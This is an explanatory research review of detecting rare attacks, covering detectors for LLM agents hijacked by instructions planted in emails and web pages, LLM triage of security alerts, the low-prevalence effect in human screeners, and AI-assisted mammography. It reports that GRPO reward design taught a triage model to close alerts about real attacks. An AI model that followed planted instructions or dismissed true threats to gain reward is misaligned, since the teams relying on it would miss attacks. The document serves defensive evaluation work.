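New kinds of attack are a separate difficulty because most machine learning assumes a closed world, in which the training data cover every kind of case the model will meet. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, cite Sommer and Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010) for the point that anomaly detection in security doesn't fit this assumption.

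Detection rules, like neural networks, can miss attacks unlike those they were tuned on. Canale tuned a set of rules on 16 types of attack and then wrote ten more types. The rules caught 85% of the attacks they were tuned on and 22% of the new ones.

### Detectors for hijacked agents

An AI agent that reads emails or web pages may follow instructions that an attacker has planted there. Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors that check the record of the agent's tool calls for signs of this. They also audited eleven earlier evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

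One of their own detectors was a logistic regression that used tool names and simple features such as session length. Its AUROC was 0.879 on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions. They set its threshold in advance to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. On the test data, it caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless sessions.

About half of the test sessions were attacks, so precision, the share of alerts that were real, was roughly 80%. If only 2% of sessions were attacks, 1,000 sessions would contain 20. The detector would catch about 15 of them and raise 188 false alarms, so precision would be 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, precision would be 0.4%.

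Precision also depends on what the harmless sessions are like. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that look like attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if every harmless session were ordinary and 0.039 if every one were a hard negative. The 0.076 figure is for the test set, where 27% of the harmless sessions were hard negatives. A company whose staff often do unusual but legitimate things would get more false alarms from the same detector than the benchmark suggests.

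A more sensitive detector helps. A small neural network that read the tool calls in order had an AUROC of 0.936. Its precision at a 2% attack rate was 0.238, although it caught only 68% of attacks.

That advantage depended on familiar tools. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names at test time, the network's AUROC fell to 0.674 and its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. A simpler detector that had never used tool names stayed at 0.830. The network had a special input for unknown tools, but no training session included an unknown tool, so it never learned to use that input. Hiding some names at random during training mostly fixed the false alarms and raised AUROC with every name hidden to 0.794. Unlike many of the language models in earlier sections, which reported too little, this detector raised too many alarms when its inputs were unfamiliar.

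AgentDojo, a benchmark of recorded agent runs, was even harder for detectors trained on AgentDrift. Their AUROCs were 0.47 to 0.52, which is no better than chance, so changing the threshold could not have helped. One of these detectors, which read the full text of each session, had scored 0.999 on AgentDrift, apparently by picking up on traces of how the data were generated. For example, "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary training sessions but only 5% of the attacked ones.

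General-purpose language models did much better on AgentDojo. AlignmentCheck is a prompt released by Meta for checking whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. With this prompt, an instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.930 without training on either benchmark. Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so the result may somewhat overstate how well it works, and there was no base model for comparison. Even so, Llama could clearly recognise these attacks after ordinary post-training.

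At a 2% attack rate, about 90% of its alarms would still be false (precision 0.096). When Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced it, precision was 0.32 on AgentDojo but 0.054 on AgentDrift.

### A language model as triage analyst

Canale's main experiment put a language model between the detectors and the analysts of a simulated company with 200 staff. For each alert, the model received up to 25 of the events behind it and some background, such as the employee's role and usual working hours. The model returned a verdict, a confidence score and a list of the events it had relied on. A verdict of "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert.

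The scored part of the simulation lasted a day and a half and contained 73 attacks. The detectors caught 39 of them and produced 114 alerts: 65 for attacks and 49 false positives. For 59 of the 65 attack alerts, the model had access to at least one event from the attack. An attack can set off several alerts, so closing one doesn't always hide the attack. The last column of the table counts detected attacks whose alerts were all closed.

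| Triage | False positives per day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |

Both models removed about 90% of the false positives. If every alert left open counts as reported, d' (sensitivity) was about 1.3 for flash-lite and 1.6 for Gemini 4. The criterion c (response bias) was positive for both, at about 0.7 and 0.5, so both leaned toward closing alerts. This bias caused many errors because more than half of the alerts concerned attacks. It would cause fewer errors overall in a real company, where most alerts would be harmless, but the models would still miss about as large a share of the attacks.

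Neither model cited an event that was missing from the alert, so invented evidence wasn't the problem. Background information mattered more. Without it, the share of all 73 attacks that still had an alert after flash-lite's triage fell from 30% to 21%. False positives didn't fall, so the model was less able to tell attacks from harmless events. Letting flash-lite search the logs itself raised that share to 47%, but false positives rose to 18.7 a day, so some of the gain may have come from a looser criterion for keeping alerts.

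### Training a triage model

These results don't show whether training caused the misses. Canale's next experiment comes closer to a direct test, because it compares the same small model on the same alerts after different kinds of training.

Canale first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on simulated alerts with the correct verdicts for one epoch (one pass through the data), then trained it by reinforcement learning with GRPO, using 320 prompts and eight sampled answers for each. Both stages left out ten of the 26 attack types. The test contained 83 alerts from the omitted types, 170 from types included in training and 159 false positives. The table shows the share of each group that the model closed.

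| Training | Unseen attack types | Familiar attack types | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one epoch | 36% | 11% | 89% |
| Supervised, two epochs | 13% | 2% | 89% |
| GRPO, run 1 | 86% | 34% | 99% |
| GRPO, run 2 | 57% | 14% | 95% |
| GRPO, run 3 | 67% | 17% | 94% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 71% | 17% | 95% |
| GRPO, run 2 with a larger penalty | 43% | 14% | 96% |
| GRPO, run 3 with a larger penalty | 70% | 18% | 96% |

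All six GRPO runs started from the one-epoch supervised model and closed more alerts of every kind than it did. The KL penalty didn't prevent this. After a second supervised epoch, the model closed fewer attack alerts and almost the same share of false positives.

#### Why closing pays

The reward offers a possible explanation. Apart from some smaller terms for citing the right events, it was:

| Verdict | If the alert is an attack | If it is harmless |
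|---|---|---|
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Benign | −1 | +1 |

If p is the probability that the alert is an attack, the expected rewards are

benign: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

needs review: 0.5p

malicious: p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.5p − 0.5

Closing the alert has a higher expected reward than sending it for review when 1 − 2p > 0.5p, or p < 0.4. Below that threshold, closing it also has a higher expected reward than calling it malicious. A model that maximises this reward should therefore close an alert to which it assigns a 35% chance of being an attack.

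Under this reward, closing an alert about a real attack is in effect 1.5 times as bad as sending a harmless alert for review. A team that considered a missed attack a thousand times as bad as an unnecessary review would want the model to close an alert only if the chance of an attack was below about 0.1%.

Canale suggests that GRPO taught the model this incentive, and that the model closed alerts for unseen attack types most often because it gave them the lowest probability of being attacks. The model's stated confidence can't confirm this, because every supervised example used 0.9 and the model then gave 0.9 on every answer.

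To test the idea, Canale repeated two of the runs after raising the penalty for closing an attack from 1 to 5. With that penalty, closing should be the better choice only when p is below about 0.15. The share of unseen attacks that were closed fell from 57% to 43% in one run but rose from 67% to 70% in the other.

The larger penalty may have done so little because GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the spread of rewards in its group. Suppose one of eight answers to an attack alert closes the alert and the other seven ask for review. The larger penalty increases the gap between the two rewards and their spread by the same factor, so the advantages don't change. The size of the penalty matters only in groups with at least three different rewards. Preference labels also leave out how costly a mistake is, since they record only which answer is better.

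#### Sensitivity or criterion

A stricter criterion for reporting would make a model close more alerts of every kind. Sensitivity (d') can also be roughly checked from the table. For familiar attacks, d' was about 2.5 before GRPO and 2.5 to 2.9 after. For unseen types, it was 1.6 before GRPO; afterward it was 1.1 to 1.5 in five of the six runs and 1.9 in the other. A second supervised epoch raised d' to 3.2 for familiar types and 2.3 for unseen ones.

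GRPO mainly made the models stricter about what they reported, and it may also have reduced their sensitivity to unseen attacks. The drop in sensitivity is uncertain because the models left only two to nine of the 159 false positives open after GRPO, which is too few for a precise estimate, and because the calculation assumes equal spreads.

#### The contrary result

When the training data included all 26 attack types, GRPO led the model to close fewer real attacks. The supervised model closed 26.9% of 186 attack alerts from new simulations, and the GRPO model closed 15.6%. Both models closed at least 97% of the false positives.

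Canale points out that the two experiments started from different closure rates. In the first, the supervised model closed 11% of familiar attacks, and GRPO raised that to between 14% and 34%. In the second, GRPO lowered the rate from 27% to 16%. This would make sense if GRPO pulls the model towards whatever criterion the reward favours, whichever side it starts on. But the second result comes from a single run, so it could be due to chance.

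The first result has weaknesses too. The six runs all started from the same supervised model, so they aren't six independent tests. The two supervised models closed 11% and 27% of familiar attacks, a larger difference than GRPO produced in all but one run. Only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups in each GRPO run had any differences in reward to learn from, so each run's result depends on few updates.

The unseen attacks were also concentrated in one type. Of the 83 alerts, 56 involved someone using an emergency privilege without an emergency. The one-epoch supervised model closed 25 of these, the two-epoch model closed 10, and the four GRPO runs with the original penalty each closed between 41 and 55.

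The experiment is one author's simulation, and the same program generated the training and test data. It tests whether a model can handle new kinds of attack, but attacks made up 57% of the alerts in the full training set, so it is a poor test of what happens when attacks of every kind are rare. It is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a triage model close more alerts for real attacks, but much weaker evidence that this usually happens, since the direction of the effect seems to depend on the reward and the starting model.

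### Triage benchmarks

Triage results are much better on some benchmarks. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an Amazon Web Services agent on 794 simulated incidents. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and other models on two sets of network alerts. Tsegai and colleagues replayed recorded logs to compare five common approaches with their own system, AIDA. In AIDA, separate agents investigate an alert, challenge the conclusion and decide. The last column of the table shows what precision would be if 2% of alerts were attacks.

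| System | Alerts | Share of attacks | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's agent | 794 | 60% | 97% | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-5, first set | 100 | 50% | 96% | 0 of 50 | 25% or more |
| GPT-5, second set | 35 | 14% | 4 of 5 | 0 of 30 | 15% or more |
| Best of the five common approaches | 1,247 | 18% | 60% | 1 of 1,022 | about 93% |
| AIDA | 1,247 | 18% | 97% | 1.2% | 63% |

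Of the alerts that Amazon's agent escalated on its own benchmark, 84% were real attacks. Begimher and colleagues consider the benchmark realistic in that 40% of its alerts are false positives, close to what security teams see in practice. *CORTEX*, the paper on automated triage from the first section, cites industry estimates of 40–45%, but also the study of analysts that put the figure near 99%. If 99% of alerts were false, fewer than 4% of the agent's escalations would be real attacks.

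Human analysts would have the same problem. Begimher and colleagues estimate that analysts catch 85–90% of attacks and correctly dismiss 70–80% of false positives. At a 2% attack rate, the analysts' precision would be 5–8%.

GPT-5 was 98% accurate on the first set and 97% on the second. It raised no false alarms on 30 harmless alerts, but its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 10%, so the table gives only a lower limit for precision. Recall on the second set is based on only five attacks. Accuracy is also a poor guide on that set, because a program that closed every alert would score 85.7%, the same as DeepSeek-Reasoner, which caught four of the five attacks.

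*CORTEX* tested its system on records from working security teams, which is more realistic than a simulation. It reports a false-positive rate of 14.2% and an F1 score of 0.78 for alerts that needed action. Its main results don't give the share of such alerts in the test set. The paper also defines its false-positive rate in terms of alerts the system judged not to need action, so 14.2% may not be the share of harmless alerts that it flagged. Without these details, readers can't calculate the system's precision at another attack rate.

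The five common approaches in Tsegai and colleagues' study generally raised few false alarms, but they missed 40% to 70% of the attack alerts. All used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, so newer models might miss fewer. With ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning with searches, the model wrongly closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found records. The model often treated an alert as harmless because of an empty result, which may mean only that it searched for the wrong thing.

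Much of the evidence needed to detect the attacks was available. Between them, the five approaches escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts, but the best single approach caught only 134. Escalating every alert that any of them flagged would raise recall to 88%, with a false-alarm rate of 14%. The approach that ran three investigations and followed the majority missed 54% of attacks, compared with 40% for a single short investigation.

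AIDA's 97% recall comes almost entirely from two common kinds of attack, which account for 220 of the 225 attack alerts. It caught 217 of those 220. Of the other five alerts, it missed all three from service scanning (probing a machine for open services) and one of the two in which an attacker gained higher privileges. Five alerts are too few to show that AIDA is worse at rare attacks. Three of its seven misses may have been unavoidable, because they involved log lines that were identical to harmless ones except for the time and process number.

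## Monitoring designs that protect rare cases

Most monitoring systems work in stages. In a security team, detectors turn logs into alerts, a model closes some of the alerts, and people read the rest. Nobody responds to an attack unless every stage passes it on. If each of three stages passes on 90% of the attacks that reach it, the system catches only about 73%. The missed attacks are also hard to notice at later stages, because an analyst who never receives an alert has no reason to look for it.

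### People who search for rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the experiment that started this line of research (Wolfe and colleagues, 2005, cited in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*), people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

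Extremely rare targets may be missed even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* gives results from Airport Scanner, a game in which players search luggage for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They also had less practice with the rarest items, so their expectations may not explain the whole gap.

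Expert radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms read in that period showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the 14 radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, but Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, since the radiologists believed that the cases in the clinic were real patients.

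*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Low prevalence made people much more reluctant to report a target (a criterion shift of 1.8 standard deviations), while the change in sensitivity was small (0.13) and could easily be chance. Smaller studies found larger criterion shifts, which may mean that some weak results went unpublished, but the average shift is so large that this bias probably doesn't explain all of it.

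The mammogram figures are less clear-cut. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, sensitivity (d') was about 1.4 and 1.8, and the criterion (c) was 0.16 and −0.28. So the radiologists were less willing to flag a mammogram in the clinic. They may also have been less able to tell cancers from normal cases there, but 50 cancers are too few to be sure.

A person also has two thresholds, one for calling something a target and one for giving up the search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of students searching for rare letters. In the ordinary condition, the students missed 32% of the targets, and in more than half of those misses they never looked at the target. Telling people to report anything slightly suspicious would not help them catch targets they never looked at.

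Feedback makes the effect stronger. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the criterion moved about one standard deviation further when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. They suggest that when targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that nothing was there, which strengthens the habit of saying so. A model trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for each correct verdict is in a somewhat similar position. Real screeners seldom get immediate feedback, so laboratory studies that provide it may exaggerate the effect.

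### Aids that are usually right

Automation complacency is the tendency to check an automated aid less carefully because it is usually right. It resembles the low-prevalence effect, with the aid's mistakes as the rare targets. If a model closes 10,000 alerts and ten of them are attacks, someone who rechecks every alert will agree with the model 999 times in 1,000.

Human review catches fewer of a model's misses when the reviewer defers to the model. Suppose a model misses 10% of attacks and a human reviewer, working alone, would also miss 10%. If their errors were independent, only 1% of attacks would get past both. But if the reviewer accepts the model's verdict half of the time without properly checking it, 5.5% get past both. The figure is higher still if the same attacks are hard for both.

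Caruso and colleagues list computer-aided detection and AI cues among the factors that shape the low-prevalence effect. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* discusses cognitive bias among radiologists who read mammograms with AI. A team could measure complacency by having reviewers judge some alerts before they see the model's verdict. This takes review time, and reviewers may be more careful if they know which alerts are part of the check.

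### Limits on what the model may close

One way to protect rare cases is to decide in advance which alerts a model may close. Canale, whose triage models closed many real attacks when they read every alert, also built a complete pipeline with such limits:

1. Rare signals of severe attacks go straight to analysts.
2. The pipeline combines the other signals into alerts, each with a risk score from 0 to 1. Alerts with a score of 0.9 or more also go to analysts without passing through the model.
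3. Gemini 4 reads the remaining alerts. It can close one only by calling it benign with a confidence of at least 0.9.

Canale tested this on three simulated two-day periods containing 209 attacks. The detectors caught 127 of them, and 102 of those reached analysts regardless of Gemini 4's decision. The other 25 depended on that decision, and Gemini 4 kept all of them while cutting false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

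In three new simulations, generated after the design was final, the detectors caught 128 attacks. Because of the limits, Gemini 4 could not affect 105 of them, which kept the total damage small. It lost four of the 23 that depended on it, and false positives stayed at 5.8 a day. Over all six simulations, it lost four of 48, or about 8%.

Linked detectors, as well as the limits, helped keep attacks from being missed. The pipeline links accounts, devices and programs that appear in the same events, so a single attack often raises alerts on several of them. In the first three simulations, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but every one of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. In one simulation, Gemini 4 kept 67% of attacks behind the linked detectors and 37% behind simpler ones, with the same number of false positives. The confidence rule made a smaller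 difference. It kept four attacks from being missed across the three simulations and added 2.5 false positives a day.

A confidence rule also fails if the model reports the same high confidence for every answer. When Canale replaced Gemini 4 with a small fine-tuned model that reported 0.9 every time, the model missed 15 of the 25 attacks whose detection depended on it. A version with a second epoch of supervised training missed none, even with equally uninformative confidence scores, but left 10.2 false positives a day.

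Redundant alerts also take up analysts' time. Each detected attack produced an average of 4.3 dossiers for analysts to open, where a dossier is the set of alerts about one account or device within a day. Real attacks would be far rarer than those in the simulation, so analysts would spend most of their time on false positives.

No rule about the model can recover an attack if the detectors never raised an alert for it. In the first three simulations, the detectors missed 82 of the 209 attacks, and 67 of those 82 were of types that Canale had not used to tune the detection rules. The pipeline caught 88% of the attacks of the types used for tuning and 17% of the others.

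### Signals weighted by rarity

An average loss gives a kind of event less total weight when it is rarer. Canale's pipeline does the reverse when it combines signals. If a detection rule gives a signal the score s and fires f times a day, the signal's weight is

w = s / (1 + f/10)

Each new signal about an account or device then raises its risk r to

1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Take two rules that both give a score of 0.8. If one fires once a day, its signals have a weight of 0.73, and a single signal raises the risk from 0 to 0.73. If the other fires 90 times a day, its signals have a weight of 0.08, and it takes 15 of them to push the risk above 0.7. (This ignores the gradual decay of risk over time, which the pipeline also applies.)

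Weighting by rarity cut false positives from 290 to 30 a day in Canale's standard simulation, while recall stayed at 62%. When analysts had time for only ten false positives a day, the weighting raised recall from 10% to 49%.

The method responds to how often a rule fires, not to how rare an attack is. A rule that flags programs nobody in the company has run before is useful if new programs are unusual. But when staff installed 300 harmless new programs a day, the rule's signals lost nearly all their weight, and recall for attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%. Adding a classifier that examined the programs themselves restored some of the lost recall.

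The same problem can be much worse in real data. In login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's detectors for unfamiliar behaviour fired 32,000 times a day, because people constantly log in to machines they haven't used before. When limited to 100 false positives a day, the pipelines found the staged attacks in those records only once.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

A team can also choose a threshold that limits how often one kind of error occurs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a monitor that scores the safety of a language model's answer as the model writes it, and raises an alarm the first time the score drops below a threshold.

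To limit false alarms, the developer collects n answers that people have labelled safe and counts how many of them would set off an alarm at each possible threshold. If that number is m and the highest acceptable false-alarm rate is ε, the developer picks the highest threshold for which

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

The false-alarm rate on new answers is then at most ε, averaged over the sets of examples the developer might have collected. A stricter version keeps the rate below ε for nearly all such sets, but it sets a more cautious threshold and usually needs more examples.

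The same approach can limit missed detections if the labelled examples are real signals. With 199 labelled attacks and a limit of 5%, the threshold may miss at most nine of them. With 18 or fewer, even a threshold that misses none doesn't satisfy the formula, so the team would have to flag everything. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 labelled attacks, which are hard to collect when attacks are rare.

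The guarantee assumes that the labelled examples come from the same distribution as the cases the monitor will check. New kinds of attack break that assumption. Even without them, the limit applies only to the miss rate across all attacks. If one type makes up 4% of attacks, a monitor could miss it every time and still keep its overall miss rate below 5%.

Limiting one type of error also doesn't limit the other. At a given false-alarm rate, a monitor with a more informative score catches more signals. In Schirmer and colleagues' experiments, a classifier trained for the task caught nearly all harmful answers, while a general-purpose one caught fewer than 80% on a different dataset.

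Another test used the language model's own token probabilities as the score, which takes almost no extra compute. On maths problems, this caught about half of the wrong solutions, with a false-alarm rate of around 30%. A separate model trained to check each step caught over 90%.

### Random audits of dismissed cases

Unlike limits, weights and thresholds, a random audit doesn't depend on someone having anticipated what a signal looks like. Someone takes a random sample of the cases the model dismissed and examines each one properly.

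The difficulty is the number of audits. If a share q of dismissed cases are real signals, the chance of finding at least one in n audits is

1 − (1 − q)^n

When q is 1 in 1,000, a 95% chance of catching at least one signal requires 2,995 audits. At five minutes each, they would take about 250 hours. If the auditors miss 30% of the signals, as the radiologists did in the clinic, the number of audits rises to almost 4,300.

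A team that finds one signal also learns little about how many others there are. If it finds three in 3,000 audits, it can only conclude that the true rate is probably between 0.2 and 2.9 per 1,000. If it finds none, the rate could still be as high as about 1 per 1,000.

Reviewing the cases where the model was least confident finds more signals than reviewing a random sample of the same size, provided that the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. But those cases aren't typical of what the model dismisses, so reviewers can't use the results directly to estimate how much it misses. A sensible compromise is to spend most of the review time on doubtful cases and the rest on a random sample, which may also catch attacks that the model confidently dismissed.

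Auditors need the original evidence, because they can't see what a model left out by reading only its summary. Shin's second reader, which recovered omitted findings, had the original case as well as the report. What an audit can find also depends on where its sample comes from. An audit of closed alerts can't find attacks that never raised an alert, like the 82 in Canale's simulations. An audit of the raw logs could find them, but signals are much rarer there. If one event in 100,000 belonged to an undetected attack, auditors would have to check about 300,000 events for a 95% chance of finding one.

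### Known test cases

A team can measure recall with far fewer cases by inserting known signals than by auditing dismissed cases at random. Evans and colleagues inserted 50 cancers and estimated a miss rate of 30%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. If 1 in 1,000 dismissed cases contained a missed signal, a team would need about 50,000 random audits to find 50 missed signals.

Airports already add images of weapons and bombs to X-rays of real bags, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) describe in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* Many countries require this system, and airports use it to improve detection and identify screeners who perform poorly. Some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the test easier than the real task.

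Test cases may also help people notice real targets, because they make targets seem more common. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, students searched for two rare letters, and the researchers added test trials that always contained one of them. Four-fifths of the test trials had one letter and the rest had the other. Detection in the ordinary trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter used more often in the test trials, but the rise from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other could have been due to chance. In another version, detection didn't improve for a letter that never appeared in the test trials.

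Eye tracking showed that the students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the extra trials, which may explain the result. Test cases could therefore draw attention towards threats a team already knows about, and perhaps away from others. The letters were simple and deliberately dissimilar, so the benefit might spread further among real threats that have more in common.

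Becker and colleagues think the extra trials improved sensitivity, since detection rose without more false alarms. But false alarms stayed below 2%, which is too low to rule out a change in criterion. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises earlier research in which only one of seven remedies, bursts of common targets with feedback, helped. That remedy did increase false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

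A language model that reads every alert separately won't become more alert because it has just seen a test case. Inserted cases can therefore only measure the model's performance, though they may still affect the people who review alerts after it. Putting simulated attacks into the raw logs would test the detectors as well as the model, but the team would have to keep the tests from triggering a real response. Evans and colleagues had to invent patient details for every mammogram they inserted and keep the results out of the official records.

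### Breast cancer screening

The best evidence on how monitoring with AI performs in practice comes from breast cancer screening. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) recruited women at four sites in southwest Sweden (*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, 2025). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI.

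The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI could reduce the number of readers from two to one, but it could not dismiss a mammogram on its own.

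| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The detection figures come from the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the others come from Gommers and colleagues, who use "sensitivity" to mean recall. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

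Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. A screening programme can't count the cancers it misses on the day, but a missed cancer often causes symptoms later. Tracking diagnoses for two years among all the women sent home can therefore reveal misses without anyone rereading the mammograms.

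There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The trial was designed to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%. The estimated ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met its aim. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result as fewer missed cancers. There were fewer interval cancers with AI, especially of aggressive types, but a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

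Interval cancers are an imperfect count of misses, because some tumours appear or become visible only after the screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers in a Swiss programme, and the radiologists found visible signs of cancer in 31%. If the same share applied in Sweden, only about 25 of the 82 interval cancers in the AI group would have been visible at screening. Interval cancers can also undercount misses, because a slow-growing cancer missed at screening may not be diagnosed within two years.

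Recall here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. Screening with AI found roughly 75 more cancers than standard screening but reduced interval cancers by only 11. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may still save lives, and according to the position paper, most were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. But the higher recall doesn't mean that every extra cancer was a dangerous one that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

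Complacency could have undone the benefits, because a radiologist who knows that the AI gave a mammogram a low score might read it less carefully, and nobody else will read it. In a retrospective study of what seems to be the same version of the AI, 13% of the cancers found at screening and 55% of the interval cancers had scores below 10. MASAI can't show how carefully the radiologists read such cases, but any harm from complacency was too small to outweigh the AI's benefits.

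MASAI tested the whole arrangement against standard screening, so it can't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images. Its AI was also built to find cancer, unlike a general-purpose language model with preference tuning. Security teams can copy the rule that at least one person sees every case, but only if a filter has already reduced the cases to a manageable number. They also have no equivalent of the two-year follow-up, because a missed attack may never be discovered.
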